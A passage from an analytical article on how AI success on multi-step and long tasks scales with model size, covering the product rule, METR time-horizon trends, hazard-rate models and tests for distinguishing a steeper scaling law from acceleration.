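Later models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D worlds in which one event physically causes the next. Scores fell as the number of stages grew, and at 13 stages GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it did on short sequences. Its score fell less when it used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These scores are not success rates, so the horizon formula does not apply to them.

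*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, in which a model computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls. The paper presents this as evidence against the "wall" that p^k seems to impose. But the result is consistent with the formula, under which a model that gets each step right 99.65% of the time has an even chance of completing all 196. The system also repeated its arithmetic operations and compared the answers to make them more reliable.

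Such voting does not always help. Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running sum with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model and found only a slight improvement. They were testing whether larger models might owe their reliability to redundant internal circuits. *LEAD* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model consistently gets one particular step wrong. The model then has practically no chance of finishing the whole task, however well it does on the other steps, and a majority vote does not fix this.

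### Success on longer tasks and joined questions

The horizon formula depends on multiplying the steps' success rates. *Beyond pass@1*, from April 2026, tests this rule on realistic work. Ten open models made 23,392 attempts at 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The paper groups the tasks by how long they would take a person: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (over 2 hours).

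They conclude that reliability falls faster than the product rule predicts, and cite two examples. For Mistral Nemo, they square the success rate on short tasks to predict the rate on medium ones. For Qwen3 30B, they raise the short-task rate to the fourth power to predict the rate on long ones. The table shows both calculations for all ten models.

| Model | Short tasks | Medium, predicted | Medium, actual | Long, predicted | Long, actual |
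|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 90% | 81% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 88% | 96% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 88% | 94% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86% | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 65% | 60% | 43% | 44% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57% | 48% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 44% | 31% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74% | 54% | 53% | 30% | 63% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 29% | 12% | 8% | 12% |
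| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 6% | 9% | 0.4% | 2% |

On medium tasks, five models fell short of the prediction and GLM-4.5 Air roughly matched it. On long tasks, only GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B fell short. The only shortfall larger than the combined sampling error was Mistral Nemo's on medium tasks. The full results therefore do not support the claim that performance generally declines faster than the product rule predicts.

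The powers of two and four are also guesses. If a long task had ten times as many steps as a short one, the prediction for Qwen3 30B would be 6%, far below its actual 22%. The time a person takes is a poor guide to the number of steps, since document tasks that take 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

The researchers attribute the shortfalls to positively correlated errors, but these would make success more likely, as the two-step case showed. A better explanation is that the steps in longer tasks are harder. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of attempts at short tasks and 25% of attempts at very long ones. Errors that accumulate over a long task cannot explain failures this early.

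Joining two separate questions gives a cleaner test because the number of parts is known. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built 250 pairs of questions from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The two questions in each pair came from different subjects. Eleven models answered each question alone and each pair together, eight times each. If the product rule holds, the logarithm of a pair's accuracy equals the sum of the logarithms of the two questions' separate accuracies. The researchers measured the average gap between the two, divided by the average size of the sum.

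This measure ranged from 0.49 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 2.37 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from (trained on the outputs of) the larger DeepSeek-R1. The measure showed no clear trend with model size. The distilled models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 1.17, 0.82 and 1.31, and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 1.49.

These numbers are weaker evidence against the product rule than they look. Suppose a model solves each question 90% of the time and each pair exactly 81% of the time. With only eight attempts at each pair, chance alone would produce a score of about 0.7. The measure also doesn't distinguish between models doing better and worse on pairs than the product predicts.

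In one example, the smallest distilled model showed a real shortfall. It solved two questions every time when they came separately, but solved the pair only 25% of the time. It used about 2,200 and 3,500 tokens of reasoning on the separate questions, but only about 730 on both together. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on solutions to pairs of questions, with about as much reasoning for each pair as for its two questions separately. Success on this pair rose to 88%, and the model's score on the overall measure fell from 2.37 to 0.69. At least some of the failure to combine skills therefore came from ending the reasoning too early.

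*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (October 2026) reports success rates on the same pairs, which show the direction of the gap. Eight models solved both questions on the first attempt 2.0% to 19.6% of the time, averaging 8.2%. The table compares the success rates of three of these models with the product implied by their scores on single MATH500 questions, which Zhang and colleagues measured.

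| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 model | Single questions | Product for a pair | Actual success on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 72% | 51% | 4.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 87% | 75% | 2.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 76% | 58% | 13.2% |

A gap this large probably reflects more than mathematical ability. In the later study's own runs, both answers had to fit within the token limit for a single question, and the prompts left out the chat format the models are normally used with. The first-attempt scores for the DeepSeek models came from the earlier paper, so the conditions may not match exactly. The 14-billion-parameter model also did worse than the smallest one, at 2.0%, which suggests that formatting or the way the program extracted answers decided many of the results. The study is evidence of a shortfall, but the size of the shortfall is too uncertain to use in a scaling curve.

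### How departures from the product rule could bend F

These departures matter for super-scaling only if they change with model size. Let M be the ratio of -log P for the whole task to -log p for a single step tested alone. Under the product rule, M equals the number of steps, k. In general,

F of the task = log M + F of the single step

If M stays the same at every size, the line for the task's F is as straight as the single step's, even if the product rule fails badly. If M falls as a power of size, the line is steeper but still straight. The line bends only if log M curves when plotted against log N, which could happen in at least three ways.

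First, later steps may be less reliable than the first step, which makes M larger than k. If larger models lose less accuracy over a long task, M falls towards k as they grow. Second, errors may become more correlated. For a ten-step task, M is 10 when failures are independent and 1 when they always coincide. Third, larger models may correct more of their own mistakes. The earlier algebra of retries assumed a fixed number of attempts and a perfect checker, but here a model's ability to notice errors changes with its size.

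In the examples below, a task has 50 steps and each model is ten times larger than the last. The four models complete a single step, tested alone, 98%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% of the time, which follows the task scaling law with an exponent of 0.3.

| What changes with size | Success on the 50-step task | Exponents between sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and steps are independent | 37%, 61%, 78%, 88% | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |
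| The average step is 4, 4, 2 and 1 times as error-prone as the first | 2%, 14%, 61%, 88% | 0.30, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Correlated errors reduce M to 50, 50, 20 and 5 | 37%, 61%, 90%, 99% | 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 |
| The model corrects 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of its errors | 37%, 69%, 88%, 97% | 0.43, 0.48, 0.60 |

In the last row, the share of corrected errors rises by the same amount each time, yet the curve accelerates. Going from 0% to 25% removes a quarter of the remaining failures, while going from 50% to 75% removes half. Steady progress in recovering from mistakes could therefore produce super-scaling even if single-step accuracy does not accelerate.

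The running-sum experiments provide some evidence for the first mechanism, since larger models kept more of their accuracy at turn 100 when the history was correct. This effect must end once accuracy stops declining, and accuracy barely declined over 100 turns for the models with more than 200 billion parameters. The evidence on recovery is less favourable, because self-conditioning did not lessen with size among models that answered directly. It disappeared when models reasoned first, so a family in which only the larger models reason could show a sharp bend because of the change in method. The published results cover at most four sizes per family and include very few errors on the first step, so they cannot show whether log M bends or falls in a straight line.

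## Time horizons of released models

Most real work, unlike a running sum, has no known number of steps, so METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR plots these horizons against release dates, and their growth has sped up. Whether that involves super-scaling depends on what changed between releases.

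### Human time as a measure of length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time-horizon method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. An AI agent, a model with tools for working through many steps, also attempts each task several times.

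For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(P / (1 - P)) = a - b log2(t)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and a and b are numbers fitted to the model. The horizon is the length at which P is 50%, where log2(t) = a/b. If the curve passes through 80% at 30 minutes and 20% at 8 hours, the horizon is 2 hours, which is halfway between those two lengths on a logarithmic scale.

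A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Human times are least certain for the longest tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 take people at least 8 hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same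 factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had used faster workers for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are and true growth would be faster than reported. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and calculated the doubling time over several periods.

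| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not test models from before 2023 on the revised tasks, so the first row uses their old estimates in both columns.)

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. The earlier suite could not have shown horizons that long, because METR considered its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

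A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is about half the original seven months but no shorter than the table's estimates for models from 2024 onwards. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the pace changed around 2024 and has not clearly changed again.

The revision also shows how much the trend depends on the tasks. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later one makes the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The trend also depends on the period chosen. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, a smaller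 change than the one in METR's table.

### Exponential growth without super-scaling

If the time horizon grows as a power of computation, C^γ, and computation grows exponentially over time, then the horizon also grows exponentially, even without super-scaling. Its doubling time is the doubling time of computation divided by γ. For example, if γ is 0.5 and computation doubles every six months, the horizon doubles every twelve months.

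*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides the closest test of this power law. The paper compares models within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. Llama 3.1 comes in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 in seven, so the comparison covers at most ten models. It uses several benchmarks and estimates a separate time horizon for each of 30 model-benchmark pairs.

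Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all 30 points of log horizon against log computation, with a separate intercept for each family on each benchmark. The slope was about 0.454, so ten times the computation multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the computation. Slopes fitted to each group separately were fairly similar, and the shared-slope fit had an R² of 0.949 over about four orders of magnitude of computation.

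That fit uses corrected figures for computation. With the raw figures, the R² was 0.906 and the horizons levelled off among the largest models. Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text, so its larger models had less data per parameter than they could have used. The researchers replaced each model's actual computation with the least that could have reached the same loss, and most of the levelling off disappeared. After this correction, a curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. Its slope decreased as computation grew, so the only bend in the closest test of scale is towards sub-scaling.

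This is weak evidence in either direction. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They ran only the Llama models on METR's own tasks, and with less care than METR normally takes. The thirty points also come from only ten models and are not independent, because a model that is unusually good for its size will probably do well on several benchmarks.

They also offer a theoretical argument. It assumes that the horizon depends on effective computation, which is training computation times a multiplier for better algorithms, and that experiments using computation drive algorithmic improvement. If horizons and computation both grow exponentially for years, the horizon must then be a power of effective computation. Because the argument assumes a constant doubling time, it cannot explain why the doubling time later shortened. It also assumes that research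 labour does not limit progress, which rules out a speed-up from AI doing research.

Plotting horizons by date can give a very different exponent from comparing models within a family. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's total computation for research and training grew at nearly the same rate as its models' horizons. That alone would suggest an exponent of about 1, more than twice the slope within the families. But OpenAI's algorithms were also improving over that period, which could explain the difference without super-scaling.

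Even a slight bend in the trend matters for forecasts. The slowdown in spending that OpenAI projected would delay a one-week time horizon by two years under a pure power law, but by seven years if the slope decreases as computation grows.

### Why the doubling time could shorten

The within-family slope gives a rough estimate of how fast effective computation must grow to produce a given doubling time. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, which at a slope of 0.454 requires effective computation to grow about 14-fold. Whitfill and colleagues attributed a factor of about 3.5 a year to algorithms (95% interval 2 to 37), which leaves about fourfold growth for computation itself. A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by 10 each year, which at the same slope requires effective computation to grow about 160-fold. If effective computation still grew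 only 14-fold, the slope would have to rise to 0.88.

Such a rise in the slope would be super-scaling if it came from scale alone, but released models also differ in their algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a strong reason to consider algorithms first. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of their computation had typically been too high. A plot of time horizons against those estimates would therefore have the wrong values on its horizontal axis. Kaplan still described computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but computation spent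 on experiments can improve a model without making it larger.

Algorithms and scale are also not entirely separate, because some methods help large models more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses such methods. In an invented example, a mixture of experts, which is a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If the reduction grew steadily between those two points, a horizon exponent of 0.454 would become about 0.50 for models that used the method. The line would be steeper but still straight if every model in a comparison used the method, and it would bend if only the larger ones did.

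Progress in pre-training has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A lower loss could raise time horizons without any task outgrowing its scaling law. But these rates are also measured by date rather than by scale, so they do not show whether the loss began to fall faster with scale, or OpenAI improved its methods or increased its compute faster.

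Pre-training loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this stage has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. METR measures its horizons on tasks of this kind. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent tenfold yearly growth to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computation.

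If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's computation, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. If it already uses half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In the first case, a plot of success against total computation would seem to show a sharp acceleration, but the change in training would be the cause. Reinforcement learning did not produce a sudden leap. Ryan Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in it might bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025, but that month METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

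AI may be shortening the doubling time by helping with research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's contribution to research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up came from AI. But if the estimate is right, AI's contribution to research could by itself halve a doubling time, with no change in how success depends on scale.

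### Exponential and faster-than-exponential curves

AI forecasters also disagree about how the time horizon grows with release date. METR tested linear, exponential and hyperbolic fits on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. A simple hyperbola, in which the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left before some date, requires steep acceleration because each doubling takes half as long as the last. If one doubling took seven months, the next would take 3.5 months, the one after that 1.75 months and so on, so the horizon would become infinite seven months after the first doubling ended. Milder acceleration, in which doubling times shrink more slowly, is much harder to rule out.

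Suppose the horizon is now 27 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If every doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential and the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 22 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 17 months and becomes infinite after 36 months. If each takes 10% more, it reaches 2,000 hours in 29 months. In the last two cases, the second doubling ends only about eleven days earlier or later than under exponential growth, a difference far too small to detect with confidence intervals as wide as METR's. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

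Jonas Moss reached a similar conclusion in February 2026 after reanalysing METR's data. Linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating trajectories fitted about equally well but gave different forecasts. If these trajectories describe the logarithm of the horizon, the linear one means exponential growth and an upward-curving quadratic means faster-than-exponential growth. Moss also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that this changed the 80% horizon (the length of task that an AI model completes 80% of the time) by about a factor of ten.

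The case for hyperbolic growth is stronger if we measure models against people. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so we can define a human-relative horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as a person. A model that matches people at every length has an infinite human-relative horizon, although its ordinary 50% horizon is finite. If models reach that point on some date, their human-relative horizon must grow faster than exponentially before then.

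Weibull curves show how this could happen. They give the probability of success at length t as

P = exp(-(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the length scale and κ the shape. Hamilton fitted such curves in 2026 and found a shape of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. Setting the two probabilities equal shows that the human-relative horizon is proportional to s raised to the power κ/(κ - 0.37). That power is 1.7 for a model with a shape of 0.9 and 2.6 for one with 0.6. If the ordinary horizon doubles every seven months, the human-relative one doubles every 4.1 or 2.7 months. If κ also falls towards 0.37 from one model to the next, the doubling time shrinks towards zero.

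With a fixed κ, the human-relative horizon grows as a larger power of scale, so its line is steeper but does not bend. The faster-than-exponential growth comes from the comparison with people and from changes in κ. Estimating that growth also requires knowing how often people fail at very long tasks, and METR has few human attempts at those.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the vertical axis of METR's plot. METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time, shared by all 26 models in their data, and their estimates predicted held-out results better on all twelve measures they used. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and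 30 minutes, where it hardly rose.

A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As an exaggerated example, suppose that models improve at a steady pace and that each doubling of task length between 2 and 32 minutes adds only a quarter as much difficulty as a doubling elsewhere. If the horizon normally doubles every seven months, it would jump from 2 minutes to 32 in seven months and then return to its normal rate. The jump would come from using human time as the scale.

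Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their estimates differ most from METR's for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and hardly at all for the strongest models. When they rescaled the models' estimated abilities, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line may therefore track ability better than it tracks human time. They add that the relation between time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than 30 hours, the longest now available, so a future bend in the horizon trend could again come from the tasks.

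### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's success curves. A model would have the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human needs for the task. This applies the product rule to minutes instead of steps. Each model would then have a half-life, so one that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

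Hamilton's shapes below 1 imply higher success on long tasks than a constant hazard does. With a shape of 0.6, the same model would complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks of a given length were equally difficult, the hazard rate would fall as a task goes on. Ord accepted that conclusion in 2026, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". The difference matters in practice when tasks require high reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of 14 minutes under a constant hazard, but only about 50 seconds with a shape of 0.6.

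In November 2026 Zhao showed that a declining hazard cannot be inferred from METR's curves. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and the other half have one of 15 minutes, regardless of task length, the model completes 45% of one-hour tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Its apparent failure rate drops from 55% in the first hour to 21% in the second and about 16% an hour after that, although the hazard is constant within every task. The harder tasks account for most of the early failures, so the successes at longer lengths come almost entirely from the easier ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 analysis.

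Zhao proved a more general result for tasks that share a Weibull hazard shape but differ in difficulty. For such tasks, a fitted Weibull shape below 1 is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. METR's tasks do differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

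Repeated attempts at the same task help test whether the hazard is constant. If the hazard is constant within tasks, and difficulty has the same distribution at every length, then two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If the two successes are more likely, the hazard rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a declining hazard. The main analysis favoured a rising hazard for 9 of 10 leading models on the revised tasks and for all 5 on the original ones. But when Zhao used only the revised tasks with measured human times, the test favoured a rising hazard for none of the 10.

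The test also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked a similar assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain had 24 steps and in 72% when it had 48, although the steps were identical. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the difference. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs with the first 48 steps right fell by 32 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps.

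Even the early steps of a task can thus be harder when the task is longer. In data that record only whether each run succeeded, this would look like a rising hazard. Records of how far each run had got at fixed points would distinguish this effect from a hazard that rises during the run. Zhao tested only two models, on chains far simpler than METR's tasks, so the size of the effect on real software work is unknown.

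The shape of the success curve also determines what a straight horizon trend implies about F. Suppose horizons grow as C^0.454. Under a constant hazard, F for a task of fixed length falls in a straight line against log C, with a slope of 0.454. Under Weibull curves with a fixed shape κ, the line is still straight, but its slope is κ times as large, or 0.27 to 0.41 for the shapes that Hamilton found. Under METR's logistic curve, the slope steepens as models improve. If the odds of success halve whenever a task's length doubles, the slope for a one-hour task rises from 0.10 when models succeed 1% of the time to 0.33 at 50% and 0.43 at 91%. This steepening would meet the definition of super-scaling, although averaging over easy and hard tasks could also produce it.

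## Tests that separate a steeper law from an acceleration

Released models differ in size, data and algorithms, so a steepening curve across them has many possible causes. Researchers can rule out most of these by training their own model ladder, but a single plot of success against size will not show whether a multi-step task starts later, follows a steeper law or accelerates. They need several tests whose results differ between these three cases.

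### Fix the axes and the baseline first

The choice of axes can determine whether a curve bends, so researchers should choose them before seeing any results. They need to decide how training data grows with model size, what counts as success, how many attempts a model gets, what score guessing would produce, and how to treat models that never succeed. Krajewski and colleagues add that each task has its own minimum scale for reliable extrapolation, and that researchers should state the one they use.

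The baseline is the task scaling law. Its rival should have only one extra adjustable number, for example

F = a - b log N - d (log N)²

Here d is zero under the law and positive under super-scaling. A broken scaling law would be too flexible for this test. Researchers should also state the smallest bend that would matter to them, because with enough data almost any real task will show a slight departure from a straight line.

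### Change only the number of steps

Suppose the ladder's models attempt chains of 5 and 20 identical steps. If the steps are independent, -log P is four times as large for the longer chain, so the two lines in F are parallel, with a gap of log 4 (about 1.39). The table shows how four possibilities would look at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters.

| Possibility | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps | Gap in F |
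|---|---|---|---|
| Later start only | 59%, 77%, 88% | 12%, 35%, 59% | 1.39, 1.39, 1.39 |
| Steeper law for the long chain | 59%, 77%, 88% | 12%, 47%, 77% | 1.39, 1.04, 0.70 |
| Acceleration in combining steps | 59%, 77%, 88% | 12%, 35%, 77% | 1.39, 1.39, 0.70 |
| Acceleration in the step itself | 59%, 77%, 94% | 12%, 35%, 77% | 1.39, 1.39, 1.39 |

A steeper law narrows the gap between the single-step and multi-step lines by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size. If combining the steps accelerates, the gap follows a curve instead. If the single step accelerates, both lines bend together and the gap stays the same.

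The gap is also easier to measure reliably than either line. Under the product law it equals log 4 for any model, whatever its size, data or training method, so an error in the horizontal axis cannot create or hide a departure from the law. A lucky training run that makes every step more reliable moves both lines by the same amount, so the gap does not change. Researchers can check the product law on a single model, but they need a ladder of models to measure slopes and bends.

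This test works only if the longer chain contains more of the same step. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested chains of two to eight facts, using only cases where the model reliably knew every fact. Among chains of the same length, task structure changed the failure rate by up to 66 percentage points. Comparing short and long tasks with different structures could therefore give very weak evidence about the effect of length.

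### Measure each step alone at every size

The last two rows of the table have identical results on the 20-step chain, so only the shorter chain can show whether the acceleration comes from the step or from combining steps. If a task has several different steps, each needs its own curve, and researchers should multiply the success rates within each question and training run before averaging.

The tests also need to measure step accuracy after a correct history, which is the accuracy used in the product law. In the running-sum experiment, Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if the model added the right amount, even when the previous total was wrong. That is useful for studying recovery, but to measure the accuracy in the product law, a test must supply the correct history, as their separate test at turn 100 did.

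A change in network design can improve performance on a composite task much more than on its individual steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) added "Canon layers", which pass information between neighbouring tokens, to language models. In some cases, performance on questions with 2 to 16 hops improved strongly, while the learning curves for one-hop questions, which require following a single link, hardly changed. If only the larger models in a family had these layers, performance on long chains would seem to accelerate with size, and the cause could not be identified from the one-hop results.

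As of December 2026, no published study appears to have both varied the number of steps and measured each step alone on a ladder with enough model sizes to detect a bend. The running-sum experiment comes closest, but it has at most four sizes per family. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) tested 15 vision-language models on recognizing individual elements and on combinations of them at several levels of complexity, but the models do not form a ladder.

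Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested a wide range of model sizes but only two-step tasks. One task was to give the birth year of a book's author from the book's title. For questions where a model could do both steps separately, they measured how often it failed to combine them. The failure rate fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion, and from 74% for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters to 49% for the one with 32 billion.

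If we treat combining the two steps as an extra step, its success rate rose from 28% to 61% in Llama 3 and from 26% to 51% in OLMo 2. Combining improved rather slowly, with average exponents of 0.16 and 0.20. It did not improve between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, which points to sub-scaling, if anything. But the largest model had also received instruction tuning, a later stage of training, so size was not the only difference. The set of questions changed too, because a larger model can do both steps on harder questions and then has to combine them.

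Some combinations are still too difficult to place on the curve. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the same series, tested two-hop questions about birth years on models with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Most scores stayed near the 33.3% expected from guessing. Results this close to chance cannot show whether F is straight.

### Predict larger models before testing them

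Researchers should next fit both the straight line and the curve to the smaller models, then use each to predict the success rates of larger, held-out models. If the law holds, whether steep or shallow, the straight line's errors should scatter on both sides of zero. If the task accelerates, the larger models should exceed the line's predictions by a margin that grows with model size.

A bend is much easier to detect when we extrapolate further. Suppose the exponent rises by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in size, and we draw a straight line through two models a factor of ten apart. F falls below the line by 0.23 after one more tenfold increase, 0.69 after two and 1.38 after three. If chance shifts each model's F by about 0.1, the typical error in the comparison grows more slowly, from 0.24 to 0.37 to 0.51. We would therefore learn almost nothing from the first comparison but would probably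 detect the bend by the third.

The sign of each error matters as much as its size. Krajewski and colleagues published only absolute errors, but anyone can recover the signs from the results they released.

A close fit to the smaller models does not replace this test. In one comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, the broken law had a smaller error than the simple law on the runs used for fitting (0.7 percentage points against 1.1) but a larger error on the other runs (2.0 against 1.5).

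A curve that predicts performance better than a straight line does not prove that a task accelerates, because averaging or guessing can produce a bend that is just as predictable as a real one.

### Fit the questions separately

If the average trend bends but the trend for each question is a straight line, the bend comes from averaging. If the trends for individual questions bend too, averaging does not fully explain the bend in the average.

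One question rarely provides enough evidence to distinguish a steeper law from an acceleration. On a hard programming problem in the PassUntil experiments, the models with 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. The exponent seems to rise from 0.28 between the first two models to 0.49 between the last two. But these rates match 1, 3 and 13 passes in 1,600 attempts. If those were the counts, the first exponent has a standard error of 0.28, as large as the exponent itself.

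A better approach is to fit all the questions together, with a separate starting level and slope for each question and one shared bend, d. The usual item response formula is unsuitable for this because it has an acceleration built in.

### Repeat the training and keep the recipe fixed

Repeating runs with new random seeds shows whether a bend comes from model size or from one lucky run. *Coupled Scaling* distinguishes three kinds of repetition. More checkpoints add detail to one run's curve, more seeds show how much runs vary, and new versions of a task show whether the result extends beyond the original questions. Researchers should also plot individual runs beside their average.

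Data and training methods need to follow one rule across the whole ladder. *Composition Collapse* compared two training recipes that produced models with statistically indistinguishable knowledge of single facts but very different success at combining them. A change of recipe halfway up a ladder could therefore look like a sudden gain from scale.

The amount of data can have the same effect. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), a 12-layer network that learned two-hop questions from a given amount of data needed 5 times as much for three hops and 20 times as much for four. In larger networks, the requirement still grew with the number of hops. If longer chains became solvable one after another as models grew, a second ladder trained on the same data at every size would show whether data was responsible.

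The number of layers is harder to separate from size. In the same experiments, questions with more hops required deeper networks, and most ladders add layers as the models grow. The PassUntil models, for example, went from 12 layers to 36. If long chains became solvable only at a certain depth, the acceleration with size would be real, but it might not appear in a ladder of wider networks with a fixed number of layers.

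### An audit of published emergence data

The reanalysis in *Coupled Scaling* (September 2026) shows what happens when these controls are missing. It used accuracy curves that Liu, Sun and colleagues had released for simple and composite tasks. The public data covered four training runs from three model families, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The reanalysis tested whether the order in which models learn two tasks is more consistent across models when one task is a component of the other.

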